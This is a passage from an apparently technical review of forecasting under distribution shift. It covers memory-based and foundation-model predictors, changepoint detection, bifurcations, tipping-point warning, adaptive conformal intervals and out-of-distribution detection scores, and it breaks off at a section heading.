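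New examples correct a memory-based predictor only for inputs close to them. Suppose the first week after the change has one day at each temperature from 6 to 12 °C. When the temperature then drops to 0 °C, the nearest old record gives 50 gigawatts instead of the true 60. Deleting all the old records barely helps, because the nearest new one, from the 6 °C day, gives 51. A straight line refitted to those seven days would be exactly right at 0 °C, since the new relation is also a straight line. A parametric predictor needs retraining, but if its form suits the new relation, it can learn that relation from fewer examples than a memory-based predictor needs.

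Many modern memory-based predictors use a neural network to transform inputs before comparing them. Replacing the stored examples does not change this network. For example, if the network learned to ignore heating type, and households with heat pumps now behave differently from their neighbours, the predictor will keep retrieving the wrong households.

### Tables of records that change over time

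Two predictors of this kind, TabR and ModernNCA, beat boosted decision trees, the standard method, by a sizeable margin on older benchmarks for tabular data. Those benchmarks mostly split the rows into training and test sets at random, so a test row's neighbours could include training rows from the same week, an advantage that no deployed model has. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from such benchmarks and judged that at least 53 could contain changes over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a split by date.

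They therefore assembled eight datasets from online competitions and from the production systems of a large technology company, with tasks such as predicting house prices, loan defaults and delivery times. They trained every model on older rows and tested it on newer ones. The table shows the average rank over all eight datasets and the root-mean-square error on three of them. Lower is better for both. The plain network is a multilayer network with no memory, and XGBoost is a boosted-tree method.

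| Model | Average rank | House prices | Delivery time | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 2.9 | 0.242 | 0.547 | 1.467 |
| Plain network | 5.0 | 0.251 | 0.550 | 1.547 |
| ModernNCA | 5.6 | 0.259 | 0.550 | 1.506 |
| TabR | 6.0 | 0.282 | 0.551 | 1.467 |

The two memory-based models lost their lead over the trees and on average ranked slightly below the plain network. The results varied more between datasets than the ranks show. The models hardly differed on delivery times, and TabR was among the best models on the weather data. Its worst result was on house prices, where its error was 12 per cent higher than the plain network's.

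Rubachev and colleagues suggest two causes. Retrieval relies on old rows being useful for predicting new ones, and gradual change can make them less useful. The datasets also have far more columns than those in older benchmarks, typically hundreds, and many are noisy or nearly duplicate one another. Such columns can distort the distances between rows, so that the predictor picks poor neighbours even when the distribution has not changed. The experiment does not separate these explanations. When the researchers compared tests on random and later rows, they put most emphasis on XGBoost, whose lead over the networks shrank on later rows. Random splits had therefore favoured XGBoost as well as memory-based models.

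### How much of the deficit came from the training procedure

A developer usually holds back some rows for validation, to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. TabReD used the most recent rows before the test period for this. The model therefore never trained on the rows that most resemble the future, although that resemblance also seems a good reason to validate on them. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) found that choosing the validation rows at random instead improved nearly every model, even though the test rows still came from a later period.

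Cai and Ye identified two possible problems with the original split. One is training lag, the time gap between the training and test rows. The other is validation bias, which arises when the validation rows are much closer in time to the training rows than the test rows are, so validation involves a milder shift than testing. To measure each effect, they compared four splits on three models: ModernNCA, a parametric network called MLP-PLR, and TabM, which imitates an ensemble of networks.

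| Split | Training rows | Validation rows | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Older | Close in time to the training rows | – |
| Less biased validation | Same as baseline | Further from the training rows | 0.59% |
| Less training lag | More recent | Same as in the row above | 2.21% |
| Reversed validation | As recent as in the row above | On the opposite side of the training rows in time | 1.30% |

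Less biased validation alone improved performance by 0.59 per cent, and more recent training rows added another 1.62 points. Reversing the validation period lowered performance by 0.91 points, less than the recent training rows had added. Cai and Ye therefore recommend training on the most recent rows and validating on the oldest, with the validation rows about as far in time from the training rows as the test rows are. Across eleven models, this split improved on TabReD's by 2.18 per cent on average, almost exactly as much as random validation did. The standard deviation of its scores was 17 per cent higher than with TabReD's split, compared with 154 per cent higher for random validation.

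ModernNCA gained the most of the three models from more recent training rows. This difference fits the idea that old examples especially harm memory-based predictors, but it comes almost entirely from the house-price data.

| Model | Gain from less training lag, all eight datasets | House prices | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-PLR | 1.6% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| TabM | 1.1% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
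| ModernNCA | 2.2% | 14.3% | 0.5% |

On the seven datasets other than house prices, old training data harmed all three models about equally. A memory-based model could plausibly suffer most on house prices, because a general rise in prices makes every stored sale price out of date. The house-price data are also unusual in how unevenly the sales are spread over time.

The new split did not return the memory-based models to the top of the ranking either. TabR improved by 2.20 per cent and ModernNCA by 2.49 per cent, but the three boosted-tree methods improved by 2.06 to 2.37 per cent. With the new split, ModernNCA had an average rank of 4.9 and TabR 8.1, while CatBoost, the best of the tree methods, had 2.1. Cai and Ye stress that memory-based models gained the most from random validation, but they base this on an average that leaves out the largest and smallest changes. The training procedure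 therefore explains part of the poor absolute results on TabReD, but much less of the gap between memory-based models and trees.

Older examples can also be more relevant than recent ones. Cai and Ye measured how much the inputs differed between dates and found weekly and yearly cycles as well as long-term trends. In restaurant data, for example, last Saturday may predict this Saturday better than yesterday does. When they gave the models a representation of the date using waves with daily, weekly, monthly and yearly periods, a plain network improved by 1.3 per cent but ModernNCA improved by only 0.3 per cent.

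### Foundation models as memories

Tabular foundation models combine both kinds of predictor. Their parameters are trained on other tables, and the labelled rows in the input serve as a memory that the user can replace at any time.

*Beyond IID* (2026) is the broadest test of these models on data that a random split does not suit. The researchers kept 142 of 1,128 candidate datasets. In some, the test rows came from a later period, and in others they came from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital or country. The researchers compared three foundation models with eight conventional ones, including boosted trees and neural networks tuned separately for each dataset.

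The foundation models were the best choice on small datasets and those with random splits. They were significantly better than every conventional model on half of all the datasets and matched the best one on another fifth. The conventional models did better overall on datasets whose test rows came later than the training rows. But 57 per cent of those datasets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8 per cent of the rest, and foundation models do badly on very large tables. Two of the three did not run on them, so the researchers used a default random forest's score instead. After the researchers adjusted for size and other properties, a split by date had no significant effect on the foundation models' rank. The only properties that had a significant effect were very large tables and unseen groups.

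This weakens the case that relying on a memory is a particular handicap when data change over time. However, some of the researchers also built the foundation models, and according to the paper, its treatment of grouped data put one of those models, TabPFN-2.6, at a disadvantage. The result also concerns only how the models rank, so all of them could still get worse over time.

Whether these models work by looking up similar rows is an open question. In the usual Bayesian account, the synthetic tables used in training represent the relations that the model should expect, and the model works out which of them fits the rows it receives. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, argue against this account because a model can do well on tasks that its training can't have covered. They trained one model from scratch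 on a single table of pixel values from handwritten digits, and it then predicted Californian house prices well. Another, trained only on a table of colleges, nearly matched a random forest across two standard collections of datasets.

Shaheen and colleagues' explanation is that training teaches the model a general way to find relevant rows and combine their outcomes. In support, they report that models that were better at retrieving rows from their own input also made better predictions. Changing the architecture to make the model behave more like a nearest-neighbour method had little effect on accuracy. The strongest models trained on single tables also had similar patterns of attention, which they describe as suggestive but not proof. The model was barely better than chance on new tables when it was trained on only five different prediction tasks drawn from a table, but it was good when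 trained on tens of thousands.

If this explanation is right, a tabular foundation model is close to kernel averaging with a similarity measure learned from other tables. It would likely make similar errors, such as predictions that level off outside the range of the stored outcomes, though the retrieval evidence does not establish that. Stale answers are a more certain problem, because if the labelled rows describe last year's borrowers, nothing in the input shows that the relation between features and outcomes has changed since.

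Keeping the data in the input also increases the compute needed for each prediction. *Beyond IID* left TabDPT out of its largest tests for this reason. TabDPT is a foundation model that retrieves separate neighbours for each new row, and a dataset with a million rows would have required eight million runs of the network.

### Copying from earlier in a sequence

In a sequence, the memory can be the sequence's own past. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, describe a forecasting method that only copies:

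1. Take the last D values of the sequence.
2. Compare them with every earlier run of D values, leaving out the most recent ones, and find the run at the smallest Euclidean distance.
3. Copy whatever followed that run, up to the end of the sequence, as the forecast.
4. If the forecast needs to be longer, repeat the copied part.

For example, with D = 2, the last two values of the sequence 3, 5, 9, 4, 3, 5 also occur at the start, so the forecast is 9, 4, 3, 5, followed by the same four values again. This is the nearest-neighbour method with k = 1, where each stored input is a run of D values and the outcome is what came next.

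Zhang and Gilpin compared copying with six foundation models for time series, most of them trained on enormous datasets. The test used 135 chaotic systems from fields such as climate science and neuroscience. Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 in each Lyapunov time. Each model received 512 values and predicted the next 300, which cover ten Lyapunov times. On average, copying had a lower forecast error than every foundation model and reproduced the system's long-term behaviour better, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

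Chronos, one of the foundation models, also copied often, and it performed best of the transformers. TimesFM and Time-MoE drifted towards the average value over long forecasts. This resembles the return to an optimal constant described earlier, since both models were trained to minimise squared error, and the constant that minimises squared error is the average. Chronos was trained to predict a probability for each possible value, which doesn't reward averaging in the same way.

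Copying improves with a longer context, at a rate that depends on the system. A chaotic system's states lie on a set called an attractor, whose dimension d need not be a whole number. With L past states available, the distance from the current state to the closest past state typically shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes roughly four times as many past states for the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection with d of about 2.06, and 64 times as many for a system with d = 6. Zhang and Gilpin use this relation to explain other researchers' finding that language models' forecasts improve with context length according to a power law.

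These systems were new to the foundation models, but each one followed the same equations throughout the context and the forecast, so the test provides little evidence about regime change. If the equations changed just before the forecast began, the best-matching run would come from the old regime, and the method would copy what followed that run. It also can't forecast a value higher than any in the context, so it would fail on steadily rising demand.

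### Combining a memory with a trained network

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Memory*, built a forecaster that decides for each case how far to rely on stored examples. Their system, REMIND, predicts measurements at many locations at once, such as river flows, road traffic or energy data. It looks up past periods that resemble the current one and then makes two forecasts. The memory branch takes what followed those periods, adjusts it slightly and averages it. The deviation branch predicts from the current measurements with a neural network and then corrects the result according to how the current period differs from the retrieved ones. A gate g between 0 and 1 combines their probability distributions:

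p = g · p_memory + (1 − g) · p_deviation.

The gate depends mainly on two signals. Similarity is exp(−distance/τ), where τ sets how quickly it falls with distance, and dispersion is the variance of the outcomes that followed the retrieved periods. Dispersion can reveal uncertainty that distance misses. If the utility's memory held two 10 °C days, one from before the heat pumps with a demand of 40 and one from after with a demand of 45, both would be at distance zero from a new 10 °C day, but their different demands would show that the prediction was uncertain. This works only once the memory holds a similar day from after the change. On the first 10 °C day after the change, the retrieved days would all reflect the old demand, so dispersion would be low even though the prediction was wrong.

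Lv and colleagues divided the energy dataset's test cases into three groups by how far they had shifted from the training data. The memory branch was more accurate under the mildest shift and the deviation branch under the strongest. The gate gave memory less weight as the shift grew, and the combined forecast had the lowest mean absolute error in all three groups. In another test, they took only the one-third of cases with the most similar stored periods and grouped them by dispersion.

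| Dispersion | Memory branch error | Deviation branch error | Average g | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.38 | 1.52 | 0.91 | 1.35 |
| Medium | 1.60 | 1.57 | 0.66 | 1.52 |
| High | 1.92 | 1.83 | 0.38 | 1.78 |

Even when the stored periods closely resembled the current one, the memory branch lost its advantage once their outcomes disagreed. The differences are modest, at most about 10 per cent. Removing either branch and retraining raised the error across the whole test set much more, from 1.72 to 2.90 without the memory branch and to 3.12 without the deviation branch.

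The deviation branch also uses the retrieved periods, so this comparison does not fully separate a memory from a parametric predictor. The result is still consistent with the electricity example, where a stored day predicted perfectly while the relation held and the input was familiar, and poorly otherwise. Lv and colleagues break down the results by size of shift for only one of their three datasets, so the memory branch may stop being the better one at a different size of shift on other datasets.

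### Memories for language models

Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) added a nearest-neighbour memory to a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Their kNN-LM first runs the language model over a collection of texts. For every position, it stores the network's internal representation of the preceding text together with the token that came next. To continue a new text x, it finds the k stored representations closest to the current one and gives each candidate token y the probability

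p_kNN(y|x) ∝ Σ exp(−dᵢ), summed over the neighbours whose next token was y,

where dᵢ is the distance to neighbour i. It then mixes this with the language model's own prediction:

p(y|x) = λ p_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y|x).

If the language model gives the right token a probability of 0.1, the memory gives it 0.6 and λ is 0.25, the combined probability is 0.225. Unlike REMIND's gate, λ is the same for every input, so the memory has the same weight whether the nearest stored text is almost identical to the input or unrelated to it.

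In the experiment on a change of domain, a language model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.8 on books. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing, so lower is better. With a memory built from other books, and no change to the model's parameters, perplexity fell to 20.5. A model trained on books from the start reached 11.9. The new memory closed more than half the gap, but training on books was still much better. The neighbours may have been poorer partly because the network that computed the representations had learned only from Wikipedia.

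Nishida and colleagues (2025) found that the kNN-LM did not predict rare tokens better than the ordinary language model did, and that its improvement came mainly from frequent tokens. Many researchers had assumed that such a memory helps most with rare words and facts, which a network's parameters store badly. But a memory that contains a rare token may still not help, because the search must find the few places where the token occurs, and these must outweigh neighbours that continue with something common. An improvement in average perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a memory has helped with unfamiliar material.

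Retrieving whole passages and adding them to the model's input is now the more common design, and it has a better record on rare facts. Mallen and colleagues (2023) gave language models about 14,000 factual questions on subjects of widely varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page visits. Using only their parameters, the models answered questions about popular subjects fairly well but did badly on obscure ones, and larger models improved much less on the obscure questions. Retrieved passages helped greatly with obscure subjects, but with popular ones a misleading passage sometimes led a model to get wrong a question it could answer correctly on its own. This happened on about a tenth of the questions for the largest model, a version of GPT-3.

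Mallen and colleagues therefore retrieved passages only for subjects below a popularity threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. With the larger models, this was more accurate and cost less than always retrieving. The threshold serves the same purpose as REMIND's gate, but it depends on how well known the subject is, not on the quality of the retrieved text.

The models in that study are several generations old, so its accuracy figures no longer describe current systems. Its popularity threshold would also work poorly after facts change. If a famous company appoints a new chief executive, a question about who runs it concerns a popular subject, so the rule would rely on the model's parameters, which still hold the old name. Retrieval would correct the answer only if someone had updated the documents, because an old article about the company would match the question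 just as well and give the same wrong name.

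## Predictors that must notice a regime change

An outdated record stays wrong until someone replaces it, whereas a predictor that receives recent outcomes could infer from them that the old relation no longer holds. If it adjusts after every unexpected outcome, it will follow noise, but if it adjusts only once the change is certain, it will go on making large errors until then.

### Averaging over possible change points

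Bayesian averaging weights the prediction from each possible history by that history's probability. Suppose observations vary around a mean of 0, with normal noise of standard deviation 1, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the mean has just jumped to 3. The next observation is 3. This is exp(4.5) ≈ 90 times as likely if the mean has jumped as if it has not, so the odds of a jump rise from 1/99 to 90/99, which is a probability of 0.48. The prediction for the following observation is this probability times 3, or 1.43. If that observation is also 3, the odds rise by another factor of 90, which brings the probability to 0.99 and the prediction to 2.96.

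The intermediate prediction of 1.43 has the lowest expected squared error, but it fits neither regime because it is about 1.5 away from both possible means.

Detection takes longer if the predictor does not know the new mean. Suppose it assumes only that a new mean would be drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. After one observation of 3, the probability of a jump is 0.15 and the prediction is 0.42. After a second observation of 3, the probability rises to 0.92 and the prediction to 2.62.

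In a longer sequence, the change could have come at any step. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep a probability for every possible run length r, the time since the last change. At each step, a run either grows by one or ends, and the user sets the prior probability of its ending. The method updates each run length's probability according to how well the data since that change predicted the new observation. It then averages the predictions:

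P(next | all data) = Σᵣ P(next | data from the last r steps) · P(r | all data).

Adams and MacKay tested Bayesian online changepoint detection on measurements from a drilled well, stock returns from 1972 to 1975 and the dates of coal-mining disasters. On the well data, the estimated run length (the time since the last change) dropped to zero at the abrupt changes, and the predicted uncertainty rose immediately afterwards because the new run had little data. The method assumes that the parameters before and after a change are independent, so it doesn't use data from the old regime to predict the new one.

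### False alarms and delay

An operator who has to act on a change, for example by retraining a model, needs a threshold for the probability that a change has occurred. For the earlier example of a jump from 0 to 3 with a prior of 1 per cent, the table gives the chance that this probability exceeds the threshold after one ordinary observation, and after one or two observations from the new regime.

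| Threshold | False alarm | Detection after one observation | Detection after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 93 | 76% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 820 | 49% | 85% |
| 0.99 | 1 in 400,000 | 6% | 48% |

If the operator judged each day's observation separately, the lowest threshold would cause a false alarm about every three months and the middle one about every two years. The highest would cause almost none, but it would miss more than half of changes on the second day. Alarm methods such as CUSUM, which keeps a running sum of the evidence for a change, have the same trade-off.

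The prior has a similar effect. If the prior probability of a jump is 10 per cent instead of 1, a single observation of 3 raises that probability to 0.91. No data can raise the probability if the prior is zero.

### Transformers trained on changing sequences

Adams and MacKay's method needs a formula for the data in each regime. In in-context learning, a trained model adapts to the examples in its input without changing its parameters, so it might learn to handle regime changes without such a formula. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, studied sequences in which y = w₁·x plus noise up to an unknown step and y = w₂·x plus noise after it. They proved that a four-layer transformer can come arbitrarily close to the Bayesian average over change points:

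1. At every step, the first layer computes running totals of the products of inputs and outcomes that a regression needs.
2. The second layer looks up the totals at each candidate change point and subtracts them from the latest totals. If a total was 40 at step 12 and is 55 now, the data since step 12 contributed 15.
3. The last two layers compute a regression prediction and a probability for each candidate, then average the predictions.

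The second layer needs one attention head (a unit that looks up information elsewhere in the input) for each candidate time of the change, so a model that is given the time of the change can be much smaller. The proof covers one change between two linear relations. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

To test whether training finds them, Dudley and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 30 examples, with the change at a random step from 10 to 20. They tested the models on 5,000 sequences with the change at step 12. Each model had one of four levels of information about when the change would happen.

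| What the model knows | Before the change | First prediction after it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact step, in advance | Lowest error | About the error expected with no data | Learns from new data only |
| The exact step, once it has passed | Higher error | Almost ten times that error | Matches the first model one step later |
| The range of possible steps | Higher error | Almost ten times that error | Takes several more steps |
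| Nothing | Higher error | Almost ten times that error | Takes several more steps |

The last three models did worse before the change because they had to allow for the possibility that it had already happened. The size of their later spike should be interpreted with caution. In the theoretical model, where the two relations are independent, continuing to use the old relation would give only about twice the squared error of a predictor with no data.

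A model given the exact step of the change still cannot infer the new relation before seeing an example of it, unless the regimes are related. In another test, w₂ was close to −w₁, so discarding the old examples would have lost useful information. The model given the step in advance learned to use this relationship, and closely matched a regression that negated the old coefficients and then refined them with new data.

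The models that were not given the exact step of the change closely matched the Bayesian average, but every sequence in their training contained a change. The model given no timing information had in effect learned that the change comes between steps 10 and 20, which is why it did as well as the model given that range. It might adapt poorly to a change at step 25, or to a second change, since neither occurred in training. The experiment shows that transformers can learn to adapt to regime changes, but it is weak evidence about a forecasting model whose training sequences each followed a single process.

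Training on changes may also help little if the model receives no outcomes from the new regime. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues found that the same shifts still harmed tabular models after they were retrained on changing processes. One likely reason is that these models' labelled rows came from before the shift, whereas Dudley and colleagues' models received new outcomes at every step.

### Changes with a known date

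People often know when a change will come, even if they don't know its effect. Dudley and colleagues tested whether this information helps TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, without retraining it. They used Thai records of infectious diseases from 1980 to 2021 and took 30-step episodes around changes in government policy. The model received the other episodes as examples and forecast the next three values of the target episode. Adding each step's distance from the policy change reduced the average error by about 25 per cent for forecasts made shortly before the change. The benefit faded as data from the new regime arrived.

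All versions of the model, including the one without the date, also included information on whether the policy should raise or lower cases. The 25 per cent is therefore the benefit of adding the date when the expected direction is already included.

In a second test, the researchers added the number of business days to or from the nearest interest-rate announcement by the US Federal Reserve. This lowered the average error for both the federal funds rate and the S&P 500 share index. The paper describes the task as volatility forecasting, but the model predicted the next day's value of each series, so the test does not measure how well the model predicts the size of the swings.

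### New dynamical regimes

A system can also start to behave in a way not seen in any past data. In a simple population model, x is this year's population as a share of a maximum, and next year's is r·x·(1 − x), where r reflects the rate of breeding. When r is between 1 and 3, the population settles at 1 − 1/r, which is 0.60 for r = 2.5 and 0.64 for r = 2.8. Above 3, it no longer settles, and at r = 3.2 it alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80.

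A predictor fitted to the settled populations would continue their trend and predict 0.69 every year at r = 3.2. A developer can reweight the old examples when only the frequency of inputs changes, but neither reweighting settled populations nor copying from the past sequence produces an alternation. A predictor that had learned the yearly rule could produce the alternation by applying the rule with r = 3.2. To learn the rule, it would need records of populations that had not yet settled.

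A regime change of this kind is called a bifurcation. In *Position*, Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) argue that bifurcations are much harder to predict across than ordinary distribution shifts because the new behaviour has a different topology. For example, no continuous one-to-one matching can turn trajectories that settle at a point into trajectories that circle forever. Durstewitz and colleagues call the general problem intractable, citing work by Göring and colleagues. Many rules can fit the observed regime equally well but give different predictions for the next one, so a forecaster has to assume something about the rule.

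Tipping points, at which a system abruptly enters another regime, have other causes. Random noise can push a system from one stable state to another, or conditions can change so fast that the system fails to keep up with its moving equilibrium.

### Extrapolating past a bifurcation

Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, try to predict regimes whose topology differs from any in training. They assume that a system's rate of change has the form

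dx/dt = f₀(x) + p·f₁(x),

where p is a control parameter, such as the strength of heating, and that p affects only a few parts of the equations. They train one model on versions of the system with different values of p. The versions share most of what the model learns, and a feature l captures how they differ: each model parameter is θ_c + l·θ_v.

Existing models of this type have two faults that may not show within the training range. First, if the feature affects too many parameters, small false effects grow with distance from that range. A coefficient that should be constant but changes by 0.01 per unit of p will be off by 0.1 ten units outside the range. Trede and colleagues therefore penalise unnecessary effects. Second, a single feature ties the position of an equilibrium to how strongly the system returns to it, although in real systems the two often vary separately. Their remedy,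 feature splitting, uses one feature for parameters that only shift the motion and another for those that affect its local growth or decay.

One test used the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection. The training data covered 16 parameter values from 5 to 22.5, where the system settles at one of two points. Only the models with the penalty reproduced the chaotic motion that begins at about 24. In the Selkov system, a model of a chemical oscillator, models with feature splitting learned only from trajectories that settle, but they predicted both the start of a steady oscillation and its later end. Simply giving a model more features did not produce these predictions.

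Neither remedy alone was sufficient for every system. Splitting produced most of the improvement on the Selkov system, but it failed on the Lorenz system without the penalty. Models that advance in discrete time steps have a further error that grows with p² outside the training range. The paper derives a limit on how far to trust these models' extrapolations.

Both systems are simulated and have only two or three variables. Trede and colleagues conclude that the method works without explicit knowledge of the control parameter, but their tests used its values. After training, they fitted a curve relating the learned features to p and read off the features for the new p. The method can therefore predict how the system would behave if p reached 29, but users need another way to find out that p is heading there.

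### Warning of a tipping point

As a system approaches many kinds of bifurcation, it recovers more slowly from disturbances. If each deviation from equilibrium is *a* times the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the variance of the deviations is 1/(1 − *a*²), which is 1.3 for *a* = 0.5, 5.3 for *a* = 0.9 and 50 for *a* = 0.99. Traditional early-warning methods therefore look for rising variance. They can fail when noise or rapid change causes the transition, because the equilibrium need not lose stability first.

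In *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer called TipPFN to estimate the distance to a tipping point, from 1 (far away) to 0 (at the bifurcation). The training data were entirely synthetic. The data combined three standard types of bifurcation with random networks of noisy equations, and included cases that approached a bifurcation without reaching it. When making a prediction, the model can also receive other episodes from the same system as context.

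The table gives its AUROC for separating episodes that will tip from those that will not, averaged over lead times. The rate-induced cases involve a mechanism absent from training.

| Test | No context | One episode | Two episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold bifurcation, as in training | 0.876 | 0.929 | 0.955 |
| Rate-induced, Atlantic circulation model | 0.257 | 0.782 | 0.913 |
| Rate-induced, compost model | 0.767 | 0.623 | 0.665 |
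| Epileptic seizures | 0.674 | 0.361 | 0.816 |
| TAC, a noisy laboratory experiment | 0.521 | 0.512 | 0.519 |
| Average of all 15 datasets | 0.678 | 0.769 | 0.859 |

Rising variance had an average AUROC of 0.572, so TipPFN was clearly better overall. But without context, TipPFN ranked the Atlantic circulation episodes mostly in the wrong order, which is worse than giving no warning. Context usually helped, though providing only a single episode as context made the seizure predictions worse than chance. The researchers chose each method's settings to maximize its average on these same datasets, so all the averages are probably somewhat too high.

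The best results also depend on information that may not exist, such as a context episode in which the same system passes its tipping point. No such record exists for an unprecedented collapse, but simulations can sometimes substitute for one, as they did in a test on water flea populations.

Sevinchan and colleagues also applied TipPFN without context to single real series. It indicated instability in a power grid two minutes before the failure became apparent, and it estimated the date of a cyanobacteria collapse to within about a week. Both series were known to end in a transition, so these tests don't measure how often the model gives false warnings.

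### Adaptive conformal inference

A predictor can also respond to a change by widening its stated uncertainty. Conformal prediction puts an interval around each forecast. For a target error rate of 10 per cent, the interval is just wide enough to have covered 90 per cent of recent errors. The usual coverage guarantee requires that the joint distribution of old and new cases does not depend on their order, and a regime change breaks this condition.

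Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error level after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next interval. With α = 0.1 and their step size γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005.

Suppose the utility bases its intervals on the last 1,000 forecast errors, all below 2 gigawatts. Heat pumps then make every forecast 5 gigawatts too low. The interval becomes wide enough to include actual demand once the share of 5-gigawatt errors among the last 1,000 exceeds αₜ.

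| Day after the change | αₜ | Share of 5-gigawatt errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.000 | Miss |
| 2 | 0.0955 | 0.001 | Miss |
| 10 | 0.0595 | 0.009 | Miss |
| 19 | 0.0190 | 0.018 | Miss |
| 20 | 0.0145 | 0.019 | Covered |

With a fixed α of 0.1, the utility's interval would have missed for 101 days in a row instead of 19. A step size of 0.05 would have cut this to three days, but αₜ would then have fallen below zero, making the interval infinite for a week. The forecast remains 5 gigawatts too low in every case, because the method changes only the interval.

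Gibbs and Candès prove that the average error rate over T steps differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ),

whatever process generates the data. The proof uses the fact that αₜ can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Too many misses would push it below that range and too many successes above it, so the two must balance in the long run. With the values above, the bound is 181/T. It says nothing about the first 200 days, and it takes 18,100 days, or about 50 years, to guarantee an average within 1 percentage point of the target.

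*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a guarantee on the average error rate over the stream as weaker than the usual guarantee. A predictor that misses on each of the first 19 days and succeeds on the next 171 has an error rate of exactly 10 per cent. A predictor that gives an infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would also meet a 10 per cent target, but its intervals would be useless.

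In Gibbs and Candès's test on stock-market volatility, the adaptive method performed well on all 12 stocks. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, its coverage stayed near the target through the 2008 financial crisis, when the fixed version failed. But they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, and 19 misses in a row would change such an average by less than 4 percentage points. The test therefore could not show how well the method performed in the first days after a change.

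The update also requires outcomes to arrive promptly. If the utility received its demand figures 30 days late, αₜ and the record of past errors would stay the same for the first 30 days after the change, and the run of misses would last 49 days instead of 19.

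## Detecting unfamiliar inputs one at a time

Unlike adaptive conformal inference, which can adjust only once outcomes are known, a detector that uses only the input can give a warning before anyone acts on the prediction.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection decides whether a single input comes from outside the training distribution. Failure prediction ranks a model's predictions by how likely each is to be wrong. The table shows what an ideal detector for each task would do with four photographs given to a cat-and-dog classifier.

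| Photograph | Classifier's answer | OOD detection | Failure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | Cat | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary dog in poor light | Cat | Accept | Flag |
| Cartoon of a dog | Dog | Flag | Accept |
| Fox | Dog | Flag | Flag |

The cartoon, like the cold snap in the electricity example, is outside the training range but causes no error. The two tasks have the same answer for the fox because every label the classifier can give it is wrong.

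*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes how several neighbouring fields developed separately while studying similar problems. Open-set recognition sorts inputs into known classes and also detects inputs that belong to none of them. Novelty detection is the case with a single known class, and anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal examples in the training data.

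### Scores for a single input

Most detectors compute one number for each input and flag the input when that number crosses a threshold. In a neural classifier, a detector can compute this number at several stages. The network turns the input x into a list of features h(x), then computes the class scores f_k(x) = w_k·h(x) + b_k from the features and the softmax probabilities p_k from the scores.

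The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these probabilities, which is simply the classifier's confidence:

MSP(x) = max_k p_k(x).

A detector can flag an input as unfamiliar when the network's confidence in its prediction is low, because networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues found this pattern for many natural shifts, but confidence can approach 100 per cent as inputs grow without limit.

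The energy score uses the class scores before the softmax:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp f_k(x).

The detector flags an input as unfamiliar if its energy is high. Suppose the two class scores are 10 and 6 for a familiar photograph, and 4 and 0 for an unfamiliar one. The difference is 4 in each case, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.982 for both. The energies are −10.02 and −4.02, because energy also depends on how high the scores are overall. This helps if unfamiliar inputs activate the learned features only weakly. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that energy often separates familiar and unfamiliar inputs better than MSP.

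The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features are from the nearest class average μ_c:

M(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features, and it makes the distance relative to their usual variation. If two features are independent, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score if its feature has a standard deviation of 2, but 400 if the standard deviation is 0.1. The method models the features of each class as normally distributed.

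Deep nearest-neighbour distance doesn't require that assumption. It is the distance from h(x) to the k-th closest training example in feature space, so it can adapt to training features distributed in any shape. Like the memory-based predictors described earlier, the detector has to store the training features.

Outlier exposure changes the training instead of the score. The developer collects a second set of images unrelated to the task and trains the network to minimise

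average loss on (x, y) + α · average loss on (x′, u),

where x′ is an unrelated image, u gives every class the same probability, and α sets the weight of the second term. After training, the detector typically uses MSP. The hope is that a network trained to be unsure about some unfamiliar images will also be unsure about others.

### Error rates and false alarms

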